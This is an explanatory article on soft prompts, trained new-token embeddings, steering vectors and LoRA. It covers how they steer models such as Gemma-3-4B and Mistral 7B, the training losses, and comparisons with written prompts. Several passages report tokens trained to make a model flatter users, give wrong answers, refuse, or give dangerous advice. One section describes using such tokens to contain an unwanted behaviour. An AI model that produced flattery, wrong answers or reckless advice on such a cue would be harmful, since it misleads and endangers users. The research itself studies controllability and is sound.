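# Trained soft prompts and new token embeddings: how they steer language models and what they reveal

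## What soft prompts and new tokens are

Soft prompts and new tokens are two ways to change how a language model responds without changing the model itself. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want different behaviour usually fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on examples of that behaviour and so change its weights. Users instead change the input by writing an instruction. Soft prompts and new tokens combine the two approaches. They are trained on examples, as in fine-tuning, but the training changes only a small part of the input, often a single list of a few thousand numbers, and the model's weights stay fixed.

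Soft prompts and new tokens are appealing partly because a few thousand numbers take little compute to train and little space to store. They are also scientifically interesting. If the model has not changed, the trained numbers can only work through computations it could already perform, so a person who could interpret the numbers might learn something about the model.

### From a request to a probability

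Suppose someone types "Give me a recipe for tiramisu. Give me a short answer." into Gemma-3-4B-IT, one of the smaller models in Google DeepMind's open Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 1 to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). A separate, fairly simple program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table, the embedding table. That row is the token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the family's first models, lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and, for the smaller model, 2,048 numbers per token, so that model's embedding table holds about 525 million numbers.

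From this point on the network handles only vectors. The request has become a stack of them, one per token, and the stack passes through the model's layers. At every layer and every position the model computes a new vector, called an activation, from the vector at that position and the vectors to its left. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, write the last step as

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

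where h is the top-layer activation at the final position and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The software then chooses a token according to these probabilities, attaches it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

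A trained vector is inserted after the embedding table lookup, before the first layer. The layers can process any vector of the right length, even one that isn't a row of the table. One could replace the embedding of "short" with any other list of 2,048 numbers (or however many the model uses), and the calculation would still run. Most such lists would produce nothing of interest. Training is a search for one that makes the model answer in the desired way.

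A single vector at the bottom of the network can have much influence on a whole answer because a model's predictions depend on context. Li and Liang give the example of "Barack", which makes a model assign a much higher probability to "Obama" as the next word. An input embedding affects the activations above it at every layer, and through them the activations at all later positions, including those that produce the answer. Li and Liang also point out that a trained vector is strictly more expressive than a real word, because training can end on a real word's embedding or on any of the countless vectors that match no word.

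### Five ways to change behaviour

A written prompt changes which ordinary tokens the model receives. Its author trains nothing and chooses only among rows that the table already has.

A soft prompt consists of one or more trained vectors that match no word in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gave the method its standard form. The method joins a matrix of trained vectors, P, to the matrix X of embeddings from the user's text. The model, an encoder-decoder called T5, then processes [P; X] as if it had all come from text. Training updates only P. Prefix tuning, Li and Liang's method, trains vectors for the extra positions at every layer of the model. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) does not distinguish the two methods. It says that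 soft prompting typically adds trainable parameters in each layer, which is true of prefix tuning but not of Lester and colleagues' method.

A new token, or neologism, is an extra entry in the vocabulary with its own row in the embedding table. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds such a row to Gemma-3-4B-IT, initialises it with the embedding of an unrelated word, and trains it on prompts that end with "Give me a ___ answer", where the new token fills the gap. The training data pairs questions with answers that exhibit the target behaviour, such as being one sentence long, but never describes that behaviour.

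A steering vector is added to the model's activations while it processes text, leaving the input unchanged. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) traces this approach through several forerunners. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes it as replacing an activation h at one chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Some researchers train v, while others compute it without training by comparing the model's activations with and without the behaviour they want to steer.

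Adding the same vector everywhere differs from prompting in more than location. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a written prompt's effect on activations varies considerably across layers and token positions, with almost no effect in some layers after the first few tokens of the question. The added vector doesn't vary in this way. A trained embedding enters where a word would, so the model's own layers determine how its influence spreads.

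LoRA, the last of the five, is a form of fine-tuning that changes the model's weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it. The correction is a sum of r matrices, each the outer product of two vectors, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 8. It has far fewer trainable numbers than the full matrix but many more than an embedding. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new token embedding and a rank-8 LoRA on Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The embedding had 4,096 trainable numbers and the LoRA had 3,407,872, or 832 times as many.

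| Method | What it alters | What someone trains | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The ordinary tokens in the input | Nothing | Leave the words out |
| Soft prompt | The input, at one or more added positions | One vector per position (20,480 numbers for five positions in the largest T5) | Leave the vectors out |
| New token | The embedding table, by one row | One vector (4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B) | Leave the word out |
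| Steering vector | Activations, often at a single layer | One vector, or nothing if it comes from comparing activations | Stop adding it |
| LoRA | Weight matrices inside the layers | Millions of numbers (3,407,872 in Mistral 7B at rank 8) | Detach the added matrices |

The borders between these methods are partly a matter of convention. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the neologism work, introduces the technique as a fine-tuning method, or a steering method, and says "they're really the same family of things". In practice, the last column of the table matters more than the label, because a user can leave a new word out of a prompt, but only whoever runs the model can detach a LoRA or remove a steering vector.

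### A soft prompt and a new token compared

Inside the network, a new token and a soft prompt of one position are the same kind of object, a vector of the right length that is trained while everything else stays fixed. One of the two differences between them is how people use them. A soft prompt normally goes in front of every input for its task, and the user doesn't need to know it exists. A new token has a name that a person can put into a sentence. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a recipe request followed by "Ensure that the length of the response is at least 600 words", in which a trained token replaces the verb "ensure". The user decides when to use the new word and what to write around it, and could try it with "not" or next to a second new word.

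The other difference is size. A new token has only one vector, while a soft prompt can span many positions. Lester and colleagues used 100 by default, which comes to 409,600 trained numbers in the largest T5.

Some methods fall between the two. The steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues each have a name and a single vector, like new words, but they come directly after the user's text with no sentence around them, and another trained token joins them when the user wants two behaviours at once. A vector trained inside a sentence doesn't necessarily work like a word either. If it was trained only in "Give me a ___ answer", it might act as a switch, and only experiments with other sentences can settle this. The blog post describes an early attempt to find out how far the new token "behaves like a word in general", as opposed to a binary flag.

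### Why the model stays the same when the token is absent

When a request doesn't contain the new token, the tokenizer never outputs that token's number, so the model never looks up the new row. All the other numbers in the network are exactly what they were before, so the output probabilities are the same too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim can therefore describe this as a guarantee, whereas someone who had fine-tuned the weights would have to run tests to see what else had changed. The same is true of a soft prompt that the operator leaves out. Because the network's weights stay fixed, one copy of a model can also serve many purposes at once. Lester and colleagues note that a single batch can mix requests for different tasks, each with its own prompt in front.

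The guarantee holds only if the new token has no output vector. A model needs one vector for each token it takes in and another for each token it can produce, and the output vectors are the rows of W in the formula above. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues add a row only on the input side, so the model cannot generate the new word and its probabilities remain spread over the old vocabulary. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also adds an output row so that the model can use the word in its answers. The softmax then includes one more score, so every old token loses a little probability to the new one, even in a conversation where the new word never comes up. The relative odds among the old tokens do not change, and deleting the row restores the original probabilities.

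Some models use a single table for both input and output embeddings, as the first Gemma models do to save space. A new input row is then also an output row, so the model can generate the new token unless the developer blocks it. Park and colleagues did not block their new tokens. When they asked their model about a new token, it sometimes produced odd made-up words, which they suspect were garbled attempts to generate the token.

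Once the developer has removed the token's rows, users also can't reach the trained vector by typing, because the tokenizer breaks any typed string, including the token's own name, into pieces of the old vocabulary. Africa and Holmes use this to keep an unwanted behaviour out of users' reach. Their entire addition to the model takes up about 20 kilobytes.

### From cheap fine-tuning to a shared vocabulary

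Prompt tuning began in 2021 as a way to save money. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that one frozen model could do many tasks if the user described the task and supplied a few examples, but it scored lower than fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues cite a score of 71.8 for GPT-3 with written prompts and 89.3 for a fine-tuned T5 with a sixteenth as many parameters. But fine-tuning required a separate copy of the model for every task, and each copy of the largest T5 had 11 billion parameters. Soft prompts matched fine-tuning on that 11-billion-parameter model, and a soft prompt of five vectors needed only 20,480 parameters. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes such methods as removing the constraint that the vectors in a prompt be the embeddings of real words.

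That proposal came four years later, in the position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim. The paper's main premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. One example is the 37th move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may reflect a general idea that no human player had. A second premise is that understanding a machine and controlling it are both problems of communicating despite these differences. The third is that the words that survive in a language have a useful level of detail, more general than a term for the exact position of the chairs around one table and more specific than "thing". If these premises are right, people should coin words both for human concepts they want machines to learn and for machine concepts they need to learn themselves.

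The paper gives two more advantages of new words. Unlike a list of a network's internal features, new words can be combined with the rest of the language. An unfamiliar label also discourages the wishful assumption that the network's concept is the same as a human one. The name "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers gave to a unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text, invites that assumption.

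An obvious objection to the argument is that existing words suffice, since you can always describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that this may be possible for any concept. They answer that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, and ask the reader to imagine doing without the word "house". This is a fair point about convenience, but it is a much weaker claim than the "can't" in their title.

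Their experiments train words only for concepts that plain English can already describe: response length, variety among responses, and what Gemma itself rates as a good response. The third is the most interesting because it is meant to convey information from the machine to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and they trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Requests for "extremely" good answers in this sense then produced answers that Gemma scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, where its usual score was 4. Requests for "extremely not" good answers averaged 3.2. The gap is modest, but when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, the model refused to give one, and refusals were often what Gemma scored lowest.

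Any trained embedding raises two questions. Does the vector reliably control the behaviour, including in sentences it wasn't trained on? And can we learn anything from it about that behaviour, or about the model that responds to it? Reliable control doesn't guarantee that we can. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts that matched fine-tuning on the largest model, but could make little sense of the vectors.

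## How to train an embedding that steers behaviour

How well a trained vector controls a model, and how much people can learn from it, depends largely on choices the developer makes before training. The developer has to choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, collect examples, write a sentence to hold the token, give the vector a starting value, and choose a loss, which is the number that training lowers. This section uses Hewitt and colleagues' single-sentence token, which makes Gemma-3-4B-IT answer in one sentence, as its example. The behaviour is about as easy as one could pick, so the example shows the steps clearly but gives little idea of how hard they can get.

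### The behaviour and its score

Hewitt and colleagues measure this behaviour by counting sentences. Gemma's ordinary answers to their questions average 42.9 sentences, and the answers they trained on average 1.2. The token has to cover the distance between the two, and the "gap closed" gives its success as a share of that distance:

gap closed = (score with the token − default score) / (training-data score − default score)

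A token that brought the average down to 10 sentences would close (10 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 79%, of the gap. The actual token closed 98%, or about two sentences per answer. The figure can exceed 100% if the token overshoots the score of its training data. It means little when the training data and the default answers have similar scores, so it helps to score the training data first. If the examples hardly differ from default answers, the vector has nothing to learn from them.

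Counting can't measure how flattering or wrong an answer is, so Gemini-2.5-Pro, a larger Google model, rated each answer on these qualities from 1 to 10. Default answers scored 1.6 for flattery, and the training answers scored 8.5.

Both kinds of score can miss unusable answers. For example, a model that replied "Yes." to every question would get a perfect sentence count. For more complex concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark, Hewitt and colleagues used a stricter score. They rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it shows the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is pulled towards the lowest. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A developer who wants usable answers, not just short ones, should score the single-sentence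 token in a similar way.

### The training pairs

The questions for the single-sentence token come from LIMA, a public dataset of varied requests. Hewitt and colleagues took 700 of them, added a written instruction to each, and had a stronger language model answer each question three times, which gave 2,100 examples. The instruction repeated several times that the answer must be a single sentence, and it offered a $5,000 tip. The researchers then replaced the instruction with the sentence containing the token, so the training data paired the token with answers that the written instruction had produced.

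Each example also has a rejected answer, which is Gemma's default reply to the same question. Because both answers address the same question, they should differ only in the behaviour. In the running example they differ in style as well as length, because the wanted answer comes from a different model. A vector trained on the contrast could therefore encode some of that style.

Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning suggest that such stray differences matter. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on two sets of about 29,000 pairs. In one set, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to Llama's answer. In the other, it wrote a new answer. With the same loss, the first set raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions, by 7.65 points at its best, while the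 second lowered it by 1.70 points. These experiments changed the model's weights and aimed to improve answers in general, so they bear on embeddings only by analogy. But an easy remedy is to have the model being steered write both answers, as Hewitt and colleagues did with Gemma for the AxBench concepts, including a description of the concept in the prompt for only one of them.

A developer can produce the wanted answers with any procedure that generates or selects them, not just a written instruction. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for variety among responses. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer the same question repeatedly, showing it up to four earlier answers and requesting a different one each time. They used the newest answer as the wanted one and the answer just before it as the rejected one.

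Test questions must be held out before training starts. Hewitt and colleagues held out 100 LIMA questions for testing. The data should be split by question rather than by example, because three answers to one question could otherwise be divided between the training and test sets. Even then, the two sets can share duplicate questions. Africa and Holmes separated two training sets by request, but 26 of the 993 requests in one also appeared in the other because the original dataset repeated them.

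### Position and frame

During training, the token always appears after the question, in the frame "Give me a ___ answer". Gemma has already learned to respond to sentences like "Give me a short answer", and its layers turn the adjective in that position into a change of style, so the new vector only has to act as the adjective.

A token trained in one frame may work only in that frame, so Hewitt and colleagues also trained tokens on a mixture of ten positive frames, such as "Generate a ___ response to the following", and six negated ones. For negated frames they swapped the two answers, so that the long default reply became the desired response to "Give me a not ___ answer". Training on the mixture generally took ten times as many steps. The mixture makes sense for a token that people will use freely in conversation, but is unnecessary if a program always inserts the token in the same sentence.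 The frame may also affect how well the model can later describe the token.

### The starting word

The new row can start from random numbers or from a copy of an existing word's embedding, which gives the model a familiar kind of vector from the first step. The word should have no obvious link to the behaviour, so that the token's eventual meaning can be attributed to training. Hewitt and colleagues started their single-sentence token from "accurate" and four of their seven tokens from "single". They presumably avoided "single" for the single-sentence token because it already describes part of the behaviour. Africa and Holmes started from "thing". When they tried "dangerous" for a token that stood for dangerous advice, ordinary English prompts could bring the behaviour back more easily.

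Even a neutral word affects the model's replies. In the experiment on short answers, Gemma's default replies averaged 787 words. When Hewitt and colleagues put the ordinary word "accurate" into the frame, the average fell to 597 words, closing 27% of the gap to the short training answers. The fair baseline for a trained token is therefore the frame with the untrained starting word in it. Comparing against the bare question would count the effect of the adjective and the frame as an effect of training. That error hardly matters for a token that closes 98% of the gap, but it could account for most of a result of 30%.

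Traces of the starting word can also survive training. When asked for synonyms of the short-answer token, which had started as "accurate", Gemma listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate". How far the vector moves seems to depend on the model. In Africa and Holmes's experiments, the trained rows ended far from "thing" in Qwen and Gemma. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they still pointed in much the same direction as "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.80 (1 means an identical direction).

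### Three losses

All three losses use the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each training step calculates how the loss would change with each number in the new vector, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation has to run back through all the frozen layers, so a step still takes considerable computation even though it changes only one vector.

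The simplest loss makes the wanted answer more likely. Let x be the question with its frame, w the wanted answer, d the default answer, and p the model's probability with the current vector. Then

likelihood loss = −log p(w | x)

This needs no default answers, and little can go wrong with it. But it treats every token of the wanted answer the same, including the many that would also appear in a default answer.

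APO-up, which Hewitt and colleagues came to prefer, also uses the default answer. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. Both compare the current model with the model before training, which in this case is the frozen model with the new row still at its starting value. Let p₀ be the probability under that earlier model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define the reward of an answer y as

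r(y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

where β is a positive constant. The reward is 0 when training begins and becomes positive if the answer grows more likely. The DPO loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(d)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). It falls as the wanted answer gains on the default one.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the wanted answer can gain in this sense while becoming less likely, as long as the other answer loses more. Their remedy, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), is a family of losses that also fix the direction in which individual rewards should move. They concentrate on two of them. APO-zero raises the reward of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and APO-down lowers both, the worse one further, which suits a model that already writes better answers than the dataset has. APO-up follows the same idea in the other direction:

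APO-up loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(d)) − log σ(r(w))

The first term comes from DPO, and the second falls when the wanted answer becomes more likely than it was before training. The second term is well suited to a new token meant to make one-sentence answers likely, because Gemma rarely gives such answers by default.

#### The sign of the reference term

Hewitt and colleagues print the first term in a longer form, with the rewards written out. From the definition of r,

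r(w) − r(d) = β log [ p(w | x) / p(d | x) ] − β log [ p₀(w | x) / p₀(d | x) ]

Their equation has a plus sign in place of the second minus sign here. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because they describe the loss as a variant of DPO, and DPO has a minus there in the paper by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. A worked example with invented log-probabilities shows what difference the plus would make.

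| Invented log-probability | One-sentence answer (wanted) | Long answer (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −200 |
| Later, run A | −55 | −205 |
| Later, run B | −65 | −215 |

The long answer starts much lower only because it has more tokens. This example uses β = 0.2. Before training, both rewards are 0, so each term equals −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the loss is their sum, 1.386.

In run A the wanted answer has gained 5 and the default answer has lost 5, so the rewards are 1 and −1. The first term is −log σ(2) = 0.127 and the second is −log σ(1) = 0.313, so the loss has fallen to 0.440.

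In run B both answers have become less likely, and the rewards are −1 and −3. Their difference is still 2, so the DPO term is again 0.127 and does not reflect the drop in likelihood. APO-up's second term does penalise the drop. It has risen to −log σ(−1) = 1.313, which brings the total loss to 1.440, slightly worse than before training.

With a plus, the first term before training would be −log σ(0.2 × (140 + 140)) = −log σ(56), which is practically zero, so the comparison with the default answer would contribute almost nothing to training, just because the default answer is longer. For a token meant to produce long answers, the same calculation gives −log σ(−56), or about 56, and this term would far outweigh the other. The code may not match the printed equation, but anyone who reimplements the method should use the minus.

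#### Distillation from a written prompt

The third loss trains the token to imitate a written prompt directly. The frozen model processes the same answer twice, once after the question with a written prompt such as "Answer in a single sentence" and once after the question with the token's frame. At each position in the answer, let q(t) be the probability of vocabulary token t in the first case and p(t) its probability in the second. The loss at that position is the KL divergence

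KL = Σ q(t) log [ q(t) / p(t) ]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The developer adds up the results for all positions. The total is 0 only if the token and the written prompt lead to the same probabilities everywhere.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the written prompt gives a 90% chance that the answer ends after its first sentence, while the token gives 30%. If we count all ways of continuing as one outcome, this position adds 0.9 log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) = 0.79 to the loss. Once the token's probability reaches 85%, the position adds only 0.01.

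Distillation is attractive because it provides a target for every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas the likelihood loss uses only the token that appears in the answer. If the model itself wrote the answers under the written prompt, the two losses differ on average only by a constant, so likelihood training on those answers is a noisier version of distillation. The AxBench data meets this condition, but the single-sentence data does not, because another model wrote the answers.

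Distillation trains a token to copy the effect of a written prompt, so the training doesn't reward the token for outperforming the prompt. The method is also useless for behaviours that no written prompt can produce, which are the ones a new token would be most valuable for.

#### Which loss to choose

Hewitt and colleagues compared likelihood with APO-up on all seven behaviours, and did not include distillation.

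| Behaviour | Gap closed with APO-up | Gap closed with likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 99% |
| Short answer | 105% | 103% |
| Long answer | 37% | 4% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 110% |
| Average | 92% | 70% |

The choice of loss made no difference for the single-sentence token, so the simpler loss would have been enough. APO-up's advantage comes mainly from "like", flattery and long answers. This may be because an answer full of "like" consists mostly of ordinary words, and comparing it with a default answer singles out the few that matter. That explains the long answers less well. There is only one figure for each behaviour and loss, so small differences, such as those for short or wrong answers, are weak evidence.

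### Limiting the vector's norm

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the norm of a new embedding unusually large, and worried about how such a vector would behave in general use. Real words' embeddings lie within a certain range, and a vector far outside it is an input unlike any that the model met in training. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

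penalty = 0.1 × max(norm − 1, 0)

The penalty is zero up to a norm of 1 and then grows in proportion to the excess. Africa and Holmes replace the fixed limit with the median norm of the model's embedding table, which makes sense because the typical norm differs between models. They also square the excess, so the penalty is small just above the limit and rises steeply further out.

There is little evidence that the penalty helps. Hewitt and colleagues report its effect only for tokens trained on the mixture of frames. Tested in the original frame, those tokens closed 94% of the gap on average without the penalty and 106% with it, but nearly all of the difference came from the token for "like", which rose from 62% to 116%. When a request contained two tokens, the average was 76% without the penalty and 54% with it. Africa and Holmes found that removing the penalty changed their measure of recognition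 by less than 0.05. Including it adds almost no work, and keeping a trained vector at the scale of real words makes the two easier to compare, but a developer who wants to combine tokens should also try training without it.

### When to stop, and what to test

Africa and Holmes train each token for 2,000 steps with eight examples per step, using the AdamW optimiser. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, is 0.001. That is a hundred times the rate they use to train a LoRA on the same models, so settings from ordinary fine-tuning don't carry over. In pilot runs, learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.01 gave similar results, but 0.0001 was too low in half the cases.

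The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, since it can keep falling after the behaviour has stopped improving on new questions. It is better to save the vector at intervals and score each version on questions that are in neither the training set nor the test set. The choice of version can matter a lot. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved their model 18 times during each run, and in one run the best version gained 7.65 points, while the average gain across versions was 2.93. A developer who picks the best version by its test score and then reports that score will overstate the result, so the test questions should be used only once, after the version has been chosen.

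The final test of the single-sentence token uses the 100 reserved questions in the training frame. It makes sense to run the same questions without any frame, with "accurate" in the frame, and with a written prompt. The first two comparisons show how much of the change is due to training, and the last shows whether training was worth the effort. A hundred questions give only a rough figure, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points if each answer is scored as pass or fail. Results also vary between training runs, so it is safer to train several tokens. Africa and Holmes trained four tokens in the same way for one coding task, and the four differed widely in how well they later worked to contain an unwanted behaviour.

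### Training on questions about the token

Every example so far has used the token as part of a request. Africa and Holmes also wanted the model to identify the behaviour, so they took about a thousand matched pairs of answers, one with an unwanted trait and one without, and turned them into questions about the token.

| Form | What the model has to do | Wanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Name the distinctive behaviour in an answer | The token, or a plain word if the trait is absent |
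| Recognition | Say whether an answer contains ___ | Yes or No |
| Comparison | Say which of two answers contains more ___ | A or B |
| Counterfactual | Choose the change that would remove ___ from an answer | The correct option |
| Description | Describe the behaviour in one sentence | A sentence that contains the token |
| Directive | Answer a request followed by "Give me a ___ answer" | An answer with the trait |

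Africa and Holmes used the likelihood loss with their norm penalty, rather than APO-up, because most of these replies are very short and the contrast between the two answers is often part of the question.

They had chosen this recipe after a pilot sweep of 96 runs with three concepts on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each token had to pass two tests on pairs not used in training. The first measured recognition and required an AUC of at least 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random answer with the trait above a random answer without it. The second measured consistency, the share of pairs for which the model chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown, and required at least 0.60. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both tests, so the second threshold was fairly lenient.

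Training on naming, recognition, comparison and counterfactual questions passed for every model and concept. When Africa and Holmes repeated this training with three random seeds, 17 of the 18 runs passed, and the other scored 0.55 for consistency, narrowly missing the threshold. Training on the same pairs in the form "Give me a ___ answer" failed in 11 of 12 cells. Neither likelihood nor two settings of APO-up fixed this. APO-up did better than likelihood on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

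The sweep scored each token as a name for a concept and not as a steering command, so the poor result doesn't show that the frame Hewitt and colleagues used is bad for steering. Nobody had trained the directive tokens for the question "Does this contain ___?", and the tests didn't measure whether the tokens changed the model's answers in the trained frame. A token could fail both tests and still make the model answer in a single sentence every time. The result does show that a model can learn to follow a word without learning to recognise what the word stands for.

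The reverse also holds to some extent. Africa and Holmes trained tokens for dangerous advice on the question forms and the directive together, then used each token as the whole system prompt of a frozen model. On Qwen, the token raised the log-probability of the reckless answer relative to the safe one by 0.6 to 1.6 nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). On Gemma, it had no effect. An English description of the trait raised the relative log-probability by 4 to 14 nats. The token may have been weaker partly because it hadn't appeared alone in a system prompt during training. Still, a developer who wants a command should train and test the token as a command, and add the questions only if the model also has to recognise the behaviour.

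### How little there is to train

The two rows that Africa and Holmes train for each token hold about 10,000 numbers. For comparison, they trained a LoRA on the same pairs for the same number of steps, with an English phrase in the token's place. They set its rank to 1, the lowest possible, and applied it to one weight matrix in every layer. It still had 1.4 to 2.1 million numbers, 140 to 210 times as many as the two rows.

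The extra numbers did make the data easier to fit. All six LoRAs, for two kinds of dangerous advice on three models, answered every question in the development set correctly, while the tokens for the same tasks scored between 75% and 100%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tokens, because the English phrase already had a meaning, and the frozen models answered 40% to 77% of the questions about it correctly before any training.

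## How well trained embeddings steer, compared with written prompts and fine-tuning

A single trained embedding steers a small model about as well as a good written prompt, at least for behaviours that a written prompt can produce. It has not clearly done better in any experiment so far. The evidence covers about a dozen behaviours, mostly on two open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Mistral 7B. The headline scores depend heavily on who wrote the answers that count as 100%.

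### Seven simple behaviours

The seven tokens that Hewitt and colleagues trained close 92% of the gap on average. The token for long answers closes only 36% (or 37% in the paper's comparison of losses), while the other six average 101%.

These gap-closed percentages convert back to word counts. In the long-answer experiment, Gemma's default replies average 778.0 words and the training answers average 1,511.7. Closing 36% of that gap adds about 264 words, so the token's answers average roughly 1,040. The short-answer token closes 105% of its gap, which brings the average down to about 55 words, below the 90-word average of its training answers.

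Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, wrote the training answers under plain prompts such as "Be as verbose as possible." The 100% mark is therefore Gemini's performance when prompted, which Gemma may be unable to match by any method. Gemma probably couldn't match it on long answers, since it closed only 39% of the gap even when Hewitt and colleagues replaced the token with a paragraph of instructions asking for exhaustive detail.

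For the same reason, the 92% is weak evidence about how tokens compare with written prompts. A direct comparison would give Gemma itself the short instructions that produced the training data, but Hewitt and colleagues don't report one for these behaviours. They also didn't score these answers for fluency. In the training data for frequent use of "like", one word in eleven is "like", and the answers generated with the token use it slightly more often.

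### Five concepts with Gemma as its own teacher

The experiment on five concepts from AxBench comes closer to a fair comparison, because Gemma-3-4B-IT wrote its own training answers from a written prompt describing the concept. Hewitt and colleagues picked the concepts at random from the benchmark's text category and used 670 requests per concept, with three answers to each request. The table gives the stricter score, from 0 to 2, which also counts fluency and relevance to the request.

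| Concept | No prompt | Written prompt | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and geographical locations | 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Forms of the word "write" | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Payment, salaries and finance | 0.12 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Streams and streaming | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Images and their data types | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

The written prompt averaged 1.82 and the token 1.79. The written prompt was scored on the training requests and the token on 100 new ones, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 aren't meaningful. The token did clearly worse only on the payment concept, where it got full marks for mentioning money but 1.56 for following the request. This suggests that the token made the model mention money in answers where it didn't belong.

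We should expect roughly a tie, since the token learned from the written prompt's output, but it is still a good result for one vector. The concepts are less demanding than Hewitt and colleagues' description of them as "complex" might suggest. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AxBench* that their concept list leans towards particular words and misses higher-level abstractions.

### Ten examples instead of training

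A user who can't describe a behaviour could also show the model some examples instead of training an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues tried this. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt in which they introduced an invented word, listed ten questions with an accepted and a rejected answer each, and told the model to use the word in that sense from then on.

| Behaviour | Trained token, Gemma-3-4B | Ten examples, Gemma-3-4B | Ten examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Ten examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
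|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |

On Gemma, the examples close 46% of the gap on average, less than half of what the tokens achieve. The comparison is uneven, because each token had 2,100 training examples and a prompt can hold only a limited number. The rejected answers alone would fill nearly 8,000 words if they were as long as Gemma's usual replies, and the model would have to process them again with every request unless the software stored the result.

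The two larger models did much better with the same ten examples, averaging 96% and 86%. The exception was the task of giving wrong answers, even though Gemini-2.5-Flash had written the wrong answers used for training when a prompt asked for them directly. So part of the token's advantage over examples comes from Gemma's weakness at learning from a prompt, and the advantage may be small on stronger models. This is a guess, because nobody trained tokens on the Gemini models.

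### A new token and a LoRA on the same data

Park and colleagues compare a trained token with both the original written prompt and fine-tuning, comparisons that are missing for the seven simple behaviours. They tested two behaviours on Mistral 7B Instruct, answering in under 50 words and answering simply enough for schoolchildren. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a wanted and an unwanted answer to each of 1,030 LIMA questions. The unwanted answers ran to 400 words or more for the first behaviour and were highly technical for the second. The researchers then trained a token and a rank-8 LoRA on the same answers, with the same APO-up loss and learning rate. They left the sentence "Give me a ___ answer" out of the LoRA's training questions, since a fine-tuned model should behave this way without a cue.

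The test used 300 other questions. GPT-4o-mini rated suitability for children from 1 to 10.

| Method | Mean length in words | Gap closed | Suitability for children | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training data | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Written prompt | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
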